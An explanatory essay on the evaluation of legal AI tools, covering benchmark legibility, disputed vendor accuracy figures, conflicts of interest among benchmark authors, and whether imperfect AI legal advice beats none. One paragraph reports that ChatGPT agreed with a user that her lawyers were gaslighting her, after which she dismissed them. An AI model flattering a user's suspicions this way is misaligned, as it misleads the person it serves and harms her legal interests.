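A legal aid office may not find any benchmark results for the product it wants to buy. Guha and colleagues call a field legible when the public can see such results for the systems people commonly use in it, and they argue that legal AI is not legible. Academic tests often cover general models, while many commercial legal products are available only to law firms and other institutional customers. According to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), more than 1,700 legal cases have involved facts,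 cases or laws that AI invented.

Existing results can be hard to compare. Guha and colleagues describe an academic study in which a Thomson Reuters research tool produced invented or false material for 33% of the questions. The company responded that its internal tests had found an error rate of 10%. Differences in the questions may explain the gap, but the company did not publish the ones it used.

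Paxton AI advertised over 94% accuracy on what it called a Stanford benchmark. The task was to recognise whether one court decision explicitly overruled another, which a simple program can do almost perfectly by looking at the words. Even if the score was accurate, it was poor evidence that the product could handle harder work.

Guha and colleagues attribute this shortage to the limitations of each group that could do the testing. Companies that sell legal AI have the money and skill, but they benefit from tests that make their products look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but may not share their findings with competitors. Academics are more independent but often lack money and access, and public bodies tend to lack technical expertise.

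The consultation benchmarks have such connections too. *DLawBench* has several authors who work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and one who belongs to the Qwen team. The best Qwen model came only sixth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. *DLawBench* also shares several authors with *PLawBench*, so similar findings from the two benchmarks do not come from independent groups. Sacra's *Vals AI* lists Next Ladder Ventures, the partner in the first-contact test, among the investors in Vals AI's August 2026 funding round. The investment gives Vals AI no clear reason to prefer any of the 23 models.

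Stanford HAI reports that the researchers recommend using limited funds to test the areas of law where people are most likely to ask a general chatbot for advice, such as bankruptcy and child custody. That seems a better use of a small budget than testing another set of Supreme Court cases.

### When a low score is no reason to refuse the help

The office might make the opposite mistake and reject every model because the best one scored only 0.562. Many people who would use the model could not get a lawyer instead. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that found low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of the substantial civil legal problems they reported. Legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests.

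The SG-LegalClarify results allow a rough estimate of when imperfect legal advice is better than none. In trials with web search where a model asked about every missing fact, Sehwag reports that the conclusion was correct 55.6% of the time and wrong 32.1% of the time. If the user would otherwise have done nothing, the advice does more good than harm on average when the harm from a wrong conclusion is less than about 1.7 times (55.6/32.1) the benefit of a correct one.

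That condition will hold for only some users. A tenant who would otherwise have missed an eviction hearing can hardly do worse by attending with a bad argument. But Graciela Dela Torre already had sound advice and gave it up when she dismissed her lawyers after ChatGPT agreed that they were gaslighting her. The calculation also uses favourable trials, since models often failed to ask about every missing fact.

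A model can also be useful without deciding the legal question. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops held in 2023, where 20 legal experts discussed how chatbots should answer realistic requests for advice. The experts generally preferred that a chatbot help users find the right questions and the relevant facts rather than give a definitive judgment. A model with a mediocre resolution score might do that well. GPT-5.5's elicitation score of 0.707 is more relevant to this task, although it also gives credit for litigation steps.

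Low scores also go out of date. *DLawBench* tested an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and the newest models in *PLawBench*'s table are older. Newer versions usually scored higher than older ones in the same family. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.499 for GPT-5.2 to 0.546 for GPT-5.4 and 0.562 for GPT-5.5 in just over four months, and GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models improved too. Current models would therefore probably score above 0.562, but only testing them would show by how much.

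Language models still had plenty of room for improvement in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* on 28 October with a score of 75.44% on 262 questions about US immigration law. The first-contact test and SG-LegalClarify, both from November, also found serious gaps in recent models. These tests differ too much from *DLawBench* to show how much models have improved since April.

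A trial among people whom legal aid offices turn away could help settle whether such a model is better than nothing. An office could offer the model to half of them, chosen at random, and give the other half its usual leaflet. Six months later, researchers could compare how many people in each group had met their deadlines, kept their homes or received the benefits they were owed. They should also count people who lost a case they would have won without the model, because a good average result could hide these losses.
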